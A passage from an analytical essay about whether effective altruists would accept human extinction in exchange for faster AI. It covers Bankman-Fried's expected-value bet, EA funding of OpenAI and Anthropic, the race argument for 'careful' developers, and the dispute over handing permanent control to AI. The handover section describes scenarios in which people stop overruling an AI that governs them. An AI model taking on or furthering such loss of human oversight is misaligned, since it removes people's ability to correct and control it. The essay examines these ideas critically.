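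These appeals resemble effective altruism's comparisons of good done per dollar, and Bostrom's 2026 argument about people who will die before the cures arrive. But they present speed as a way to save lives, so they don't support the idea that speed is worth having whatever it does to us. Their fault is that they include the deaths from delay but leave out the deaths from failure. A donor who believed the Singularity Institute's appeal might have helped to pay for a gamble without knowing it. The Singularity Institute later described its purpose as making the consequences of an intelligence explosion "good rather than bad."

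### Early effective altruists on growth

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to found GiveWell in 2007. It looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and effective altruists have relied on it ever since. In 2013 posts on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky was broadly optimistic about progress. Economic growth and new technology had made people far better off over the past few centuries, so he expected that helping people become healthier and richer would usually have further good effects that nobody could trace in detail. For example, a child who doesn't get malaria may grow up to run a business or teach a class.

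This is probably the most favourable view of general progress in the movement's early writing, and it is a mild one. Karnofsky was generalising from the historical record, and such generalisations have exceptions. His view doesn't imply that growth would be worth having if it ended in extinction, or even that a technology with a serious chance of killing everyone should arrive sooner.

Others in and around the movement doubted even the mild view. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, and his colleague Anna Salamon recommended prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that adds to it, a version of differential technological development. The essayist Brian Tomasik, whose main concern is preventing suffering, made a similar case the next year in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*. He feared that fast development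 would produce extremely powerful tools, AI above all, before society had worked out how to use them. He wanted more philosophy and better institutions for cooperation to come first.

Yudkowsky went further in a June 2013 forum post, where he wrote that he suspected Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance of getting a friendly AI. Many people can work on making AI more powerful at the same time, and more money and faster computers speed up their work. He thought that making AI safe depends more on a few people having one idea after another, which money does little to speed up. For example, if the safety work needs thirty years, and faster growth brings AI forward from forty years away to twenty without speeding up that work, AI arrives ten years before the safety work is finished.

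He was unsure of the conclusion, because a poorer world might also be more quarrelsome. He asked whether a good person should pass up chances to help the economy grow, but he didn't recommend that anyone set out to damage it. Thirteen years earlier he had wanted the singularity by 2005, but now he wondered whether even ordinary economic growth was too fast.

In *On Progress and Prosperity*, which he posted on the movement's forum in 2014, Christiano argued that the overall speed of progress matters much less for the distant future than people assume. He accepted that progress makes people's lives better now, but he expected it to level off eventually, and a society that reached the plateau a little sooner would hardly be different a million years later. Faster progress would also shorten our exposure to natural dangers, but he considered those small, and he thought it tended to bring human-made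 dangers sooner.

These writers all judged faster technological progress by its consequences, and their conclusions ranged from mildly good to mildly bad. Anyone who believed that faster technology was worth human extinction would have found the discussion bizarre. It is also awkward for critics because several of the people most worried about AI were the least enthusiastic about growth.

### Bankman-Fried's double-or-nothing bet

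One very prominent effective altruist, FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, did say he would risk the world's destruction. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the second Earth was a real addition and not a planet that people would have settled anyway. When Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence."

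The answer follows from maximising expected value when value has no upper limit. If one Earth is worth 1, a round of the game is worth 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, which is 2% better than not playing. With two Earths, all the numbers double but the choice is the same, so there is never a reason to stop.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if it is | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
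| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 35 | 1 in 17 billion | 34 billion | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1 in 1.7 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

The last column keeps growing while the second falls towards zero. After 35 rounds, the expected number of Earths has doubled, but everyone is almost certainly dead. A person who never stops playing is certain to lose everything eventually, even though each round looks like an improvement.

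If value has a ceiling, as in Jones's bounded utility functions, a person should stop playing once her world is worth more than 51% of the maximum, because a 51% chance of even the best possible world is worth less than what she has.

Philosophers in the movement had warned about bets like this for years. In 2009 Bostrom published *Pascal's Mugging*, a comic dialogue in which an unarmed mugger talks a philosopher out of his wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward. In 2021 Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas circulated a more formal treatment of the problem, *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. They imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her ten years instead, with a probability of 99.9%. She accepts, and he repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and reducing her remaining chance by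 a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, her chance of living through the night is less than one in 10²¹.

Beckstead and Thomas didn't claim to have a fully satisfying solution. Someone who refuses to trade at some point must turn down an enormous gain to avoid a minute extra risk, which they also consider hard to defend. The only other option they find is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. So they had shown that Bankman-Fried's position has a terrible consequence, and that every alternative has a drawback too. He seems to have been unusual in accepting that consequence so cheerfully. By the time of the interview, Beckstead worked for him, running the FTX Future Fund, which gave away Bankman-Fried's money. Beckstead's paper on why such reasoning is paradoxical evidently had little effect on Bankman-Fried's views.

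Karnofsky had offered a more practical defence in 2011, when he argued on GiveWell's blog that people shouldn't take estimates of expected value literally. The more extraordinary the promised benefit and the rougher the evidence, the more we should mark the estimate down. In real life nobody knows that a gamble has a 51% chance of success. This is good advice for a donor, but it can't answer Cowen, whose question specified the odds.

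Bankman-Fried's answer is the clearest endorsement of the gamble claim by an important effective altruist. It concerned an imaginary game with no technology to hurry and no AI to replace us, in which waiting would have gained nothing. Still, it shows that the danger Hendrycks describes is not purely hypothetical, because a man who controlled billions of dollars and believed in total utilitarianism did not reject staking humanity on slightly favourable odds when asked about it.

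### How much shared ancestry proves

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, offers a theory that would connect all these texts, calling effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism." In this account, transhumanists found around 2000 that their libertarian politics and unlimited optimism put people off. In 2002 one of them, James Hughes, advised the others to stress safety and fairness. Some then presented their technologies as a way to save lives, while others, led by Bostrom, presented themselves as guardians against the technologies' dangers. Effective altruism, in Gleiberman's telling, attracted people with malaria nets and then led them to the transhumanist agenda, renamed longtermism.

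Gleiberman shows considerable continuity between the transhumanists and the longtermists, beyond Bostrom's early collaboration with Ord. Space settlement, digital minds and superintelligence were on both groups' lists. The longtermists also kept the transhumanists' attitude to giving up technology. Gleiberman quotes Soares as writing in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy "comparable (on an astronomical scale)" to AGI wiping us out. Taken literally, this implies that launching AGI with a 90% risk of extinction would be better than a permanent ban, because the launch might avoid both tragedies.

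But Soares was also Yudkowsky's co-author on the book against building superintelligence. He wants the technology to exist one day but wants everyone to stop working on it now. The charge is about how much risk people would take to get AI sooner, and a shared hope for what it could eventually bring is very little evidence of that.

Gleiberman's history counts against the part of the charge that concerns speed. Gleiberman says that the movement discarded the techno-optimism of the 1990s for "sober calls for safety and global well-being," and explains this as inoculation, meaning that it admitted the project's flaws in advance to protect it from attack. Some people may well have used talk of safety in that way, and Hughes's advice was openly strategic. But a sincere convert to caution would have written the same things. Yudkowsky ridiculed his own earlier case for the technology in his 2008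 essays, which would be a strange tactic, and he has since asked governments to ban it, which an advocate in disguise would be unlikely to do.

Transhumanists who wanted to press ahead also noticed that Bostrom had broken with them. An essay that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted called his idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit," because he treated risk as a threat rather than an opportunity. Ben Goertzel, a transhumanist who builds AI systems, wrote a long review disputing Bostrom's fears. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) summarised Bostrom as thinking that governments should regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps restrict the work to a small set of approved researchers.

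Not everyone who founded effective altruism came from this background, either. Gleiberman writes that its key thinkers were all "directly or peripherally involved in transhumanism," but this requires a very broad reading of "peripherally." Karnofsky, for example, came from a hedge fund. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) assessed Yudkowsky's organisation as a place to give money, declined to recommend it, and listed his objections at length. Muehlhauser, the organisation's director, read a draft and conceded that many of them were right. Since Karnofsky had helped build the movement's work on global poverty, this is some evidence against the view that such work was only a stepping stone to the transhumanists' agenda.

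## What effective altruists did about AI development

In 2012 Karnofsky declined to recommend giving money to Yudkowsky's organisation. By 2017 he was running Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mainly gives away Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, and it granted $30 million to OpenAI. People who accuse effective altruists of speeding up AI often start with that grant. The movement's thinkers wrote about safety, but some of its money and many of its members went into the companies now racing to build superintelligence.

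### Money and staff

OpenAI was still a charity in 2017, when Karnofsky joined its board. Open Philanthropy said it expected to do good mainly by having a say in OpenAI's approach to safety, rather than through the extra funding. It disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy's grant made up nearly a quarter of the about $130 million in total donations that OpenAI later reported raising as a charity.

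DeepMind's early support came from Yudkowsky's circle, before EA had a name. Its founders met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference, and he became one of their first backers. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and has given heavily to research on existential risk, was another. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million, some of it from Moskovitz. Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic the following year.

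Mathur notes that Tallinn could make billions of dollars from Anthropic, and quotes his defence: "I'm investing because I'm terrified AI will kill us all." The possible profit gives Tallinn a reason to say this even if it is untrue, but he has also acted against his financial interest. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking every AI company to stop training its most powerful models for at least six months, which would have applied to Anthropic too.

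Effective altruists took jobs in AI as well as funding work on it. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is now president, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving the foundation after almost seven years to help design Claude's character. He recalls an early summary of the hypotheses his team there investigated: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Someone who expects AI to be bad might join a company to make it less bad, but he also contributes his talent and reputation to developing the technology he fears.

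Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that its public sale of shares will bring the movement billions of dollars. The description is exaggerated, since Amodei now distances himself from EA and many of the company's investors have no connection to it, but the prediction looks sound. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. MacAskill told The Sunday Times to expect "a huge unlock of charitable money," as nescio13 records. This gives the movement a motive to be lenient with a company that may be endangering everyone, since a charity that expects Anthropic shares to pay for its malaria nets will find it harder to demand that Anthropic stop. It doesn't suggest that anyone finds extinction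 acceptable.

### Paying for caution

By the mid-2020s, Open Philanthropy had spent several hundred million dollars on reducing the risks of AI, many times what it gave OpenAI. The recipients included Yudkowsky's organisation and the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. The center's political arm co-sponsored a 2024 California bill to impose safety rules on the developers of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. A foundation that wanted AI as soon as possible, whatever the danger, would be unlikely to have funded people who were trying to restrain it.

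But safety research can also speed up AI development. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes Amodei saying in 2017 that OpenAI's safety team so far consisted of himself and Christiano. The two helped develop a way of training AI on people's judgments of its behaviour, as a step towards AI that does what people want. OpenAI later used the method to turn a model that continued text into ChatGPT, whose success intensified the commercial race.

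The scientist Michael Nielsen, whom nescio13 quotes at length, argues that researchers who make AI systems better behaved also help companies sell them, and that the companies then hire more such researchers. In November 2026 Nielsen took his well-known textbook on neural networks offline because he didn't want to train people for this work. His argument doesn't cover all safety research. If a test reveals that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company has a reason to hold the model back. But nobody can work out how the movement affected the speed of AI development by comparing the OpenAI grant with the safety grants.

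Much of EA's money goes to causes other than AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and development "gets much more money than AI," eNCA reports. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, credits donations through GiveWell with saving about 340,000 lives, mostly those of young children. Many effective altruists had no part in funding AI companies, though this record is no defence of those who did.

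### The accusation of obstruction

American officials accused effective altruists of obstructing the government, rather than of building dangerous AI as Torres and others had. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complaining that effective altruists used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military. Emil Michael, who runs the Pentagon's research, called their ideology "dangerous." David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described groups with ties to EA as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation.

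In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, the technology executive Sankar (2026) compared effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims to know where history is going and makes everyone else comply. He believes they want to restrict Americans' access to AI. Torres could accept much of the comparison, since both critics object to a small, well-funded group deciding humanity's future without consulting everyone else. They disagree about whether the group is speeding up AI development or slowing it down.

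Forlini suggests that the administration attacked EA to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to new laws. Officials feared that China would gain ground and the stock market would fall. Their motives make them unreliable sources on what effective altruists believe, but they are right that many effective altruists have worked to get AI regulated. The founders of e/acc had made the same complaint in 2022.

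A more cynical theory reconciles the two accusations. AI companies might exaggerate the danger to get rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Alexander answers that Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in 2013, when OpenAI did not yet exist and he didn't work in technology. The record of that debate, with Yudkowsky and others, runs to 62 pages. This is good evidence that his fear is sincere, but not that every rule his company favours would make people safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought a draft bill that leaked from the company was "not clearly superior to passing nothing," because it would have overridden so much state law.

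### Why people who fear AI build it

Effective altruists who join AI companies usually rely on an argument about who else would be building the technology.

1. Somebody will build superintelligence before long, whatever we do.
2. Some developers would take much more care than others.
3. The leading developers have the most influence over how it turns out, because they see new dangers first and governments listen to them.
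4. Careful people should therefore try to be among the leaders.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 10% if a careful one does. If a careful company joins the race and has a 30% chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17%. Its founders can therefore believe that they are making everyone safer, even while working on something with a 10% chance of killing everyone.

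However, an extra competitor may make all the companies hurry. Let *q* be the careful company's chance of winning, *R* the risk if a careless company wins, *c* the risk if the careful one does, and *a* the amount that the added haste contributes to both risks. Joining makes people safer only if

*q* × (*R* − *c*) > *a*.

With the numbers above, joining does more harm than good if the added haste raises the risk by more than three percentage points. Nobody has measured this increase, *a*, and founders who want to start a company are tempted to assume it is small.

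Speed is only a drawback in this argument, whereas an accelerationist would count it as a benefit. If the first premise stopped being true, someone who was building AI only because others would do it anyway should want all the companies to stop together, while an accelerationist should want them all to carry on.

By that test, Amodei's record looks more like the first than the second. In 2017 he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, that he feared an arms race in which AI developers neglected safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. According to Alexander, Amodei hired Page Hedley as a policy adviser at OpenAI, and Hedley proposed a coalition of companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would win. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay proposing that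 companies slow down their most advanced research. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, wanted him to go further, while Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown.

But a company risks little by proposing a joint slowdown when the others are likely to refuse. Amodei feared an arms race, yet he added a competitor to it when he left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September and is speeding up work on the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). nescio13 calls the people who run the leading companies accelerationists, because they leave everyone else too little time to build defences. The label is a plausible description of their effect but a poor guide to their motives.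 How well it describes their effect depends on how much slower OpenAI and Google would have gone without Anthropic close behind.

The premise that others will build AI anyway also becomes truer as more people act on it. Four companies might each decide not to quit because quitting alone would, they think, reduce the risk by only half a percentage point, even if all four would accept a joint halt that reduced it by ten points. An effective altruist who joins one of them, even for good reasons, makes it a little easier for the other three to say that stopping is impossible.

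Some insiders have rejected the argument. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 9 over the risk of extinction. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, and quotes Coxon's accusation that the company was "gambling with our lives." The day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety released a statement about the company's risk-taking. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have now signed it. Mowshowitz is more sympathetic to Anthropic but writes that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment."

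An effective altruist could believe the argument about careful developers and still hold the gamble claim. Forlini writes that many effective altruists joined the companies because they had great hopes for AI as well as great fears. Anyone who rejected a workable joint pause because it would delay cures would be risking extinction for the sake of the technology. The argument about careful developers would not justify that choice, because it justifies only the risk that would exist without those developers.

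### The dispute over handover

In November the public argument shifted from whether AI would kill people to whether people should let it rule them. Most supporters of AI rule assume that humans will survive and benefit from it.

In *Handing over humanity*, the blogger Teslo (2026) opens with a man who builds AI at one of the big companies and expects a benevolent AI to rule us permanently. He told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but thought it much better than his worst fear, that everyone might die. Teslo also describes a more willing supporter of handing over control, Scott Alexander. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and ours.

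Teslo distinguishes such people from successionists. She has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but writes that this "doesn't seem like a popular or common position." She objects to handover mainly because hardly anyone outside these circles has agreed to it, and because it would leave people comfortable but with no say in where their civilisation was going.

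The Axios report on Anthropic relies on unnamed sources familiar with the company's internal discussions. Mills wrote that a consensus had developed "among some employees," without specifying how many. She also mentioned an old company slide, made public through a lawsuit, that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box." In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that the company had fully approved it.

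In his reply, Amodei distinguished governing from doing particular jobs. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he opposes handing government to AI but thinks it is often desirable to let AI drive a car or design a cancer drug. Castro quotes him as wanting AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes." In February, he said people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which would be consistent with this distinction if he meant tasks such as driving.

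Amodei's denial is harder to reconcile with a suggestion in his 2024 essay, which described a possible economy in which AIs would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in humans. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He presented this as only one possibility and said the AIs could base their decisions on human values, so it isn't proof that he favours handing control to AIs. But The Straits Times points out that his denial didn't address his earlier remarks.

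In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) says it is reasonable to infer that Amodei and other Anthropic leaders support handover to AI, based on Amodei's writing and the other leaders' more explicit statements. He also calls the view mainstream among effective altruists. Mowshowitz disagrees about Amodei and thinks his denial is consistent with everything else he has said in public. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that trying to build machines that replace people is itself undemocratic because nobody voted for it.

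Mowshowitz also argues that most AI companies reject handover without having a better plan. He considers every other approach he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. If he is right, a company's leaders could sincerely oppose handover and still bring it about. For example, a government might keep the legal power to overrule an AI but stop using that power, because the AI is nearly always right and nobody can follow its reasoning.

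Handing control to an AI could still end in extinction if people misjudged the AI. A supporter might accept that risk because she thought humans with superintelligence would be more dangerous to each other. She might still be happy to wait a century to be surer of the AI.

### Estimates and surveys

Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community, and a larger share of people inside the AI companies, support handover. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has long worked on extinction risk, gave figures for views much closer to the charge. He recalled that more than 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction argued that human extinction from AI would be morally acceptable, and that about another 5% argued it would be good.

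| Source | Whose views | What the figure covers | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | AI professionals he had talked to about extinction | Extinction from AI would be acceptable, or good | Over 5%, plus about 5% | His memory of conversations |
| Teslo | The AI safety community | Support for handover | 30–40% | Personal estimate |
| Mills | Anthropic employees | Support for handover in many cases | "Some" | Unnamed insiders |
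| Grace and colleagues | 1,580 AI researchers | At least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Over half | Survey, 2024 |

Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote her essay. If she had asked thirty people chosen at random and about a third had supported handover, the true share could easily have been 17 percentage points higher or lower, and the people a newcomer meets aren't a random sample. Critch had many more years of conversations to draw on, but people with startling opinions are easier to remember, and those willing to discuss extinction with him may not have been typical. His figures are also about AI professionals in general, a group that would include Sutton, who isn't an effective altruist.

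The survey by Grace and colleagues, which Alexander cites, covered researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at major conferences. It is much better evidence than anyone's impression, but it measured what researchers expected, not what they would accept. Its question also combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment," so a researcher who expected AI to rule over living humans could give the same answer as one who expected everyone to die.

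Forlini cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists, but only for their politics and demographics: about 70% lean left, 69% are men, and the average age is 32. Olvera, who has been involved in EA since about 2017, says that many members, even among those who work on AI safety, don't believe AI will kill us all. This is another insider's impression of what people expect.

A survey of how many effective altruists accept human extinction in exchange for faster technology would have to offer them that trade. It could ask whether they would accept an extra 1% risk of human extinction to get superintelligence ten years sooner, if every other developer had agreed to wait. Without that condition, some might say yes only because they expect a careless company to get there first otherwise. The survey would also need separate questions on whether happy AIs could make up for the loss of humanity and whether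 people should ever give AI permanent control while they are still alive.
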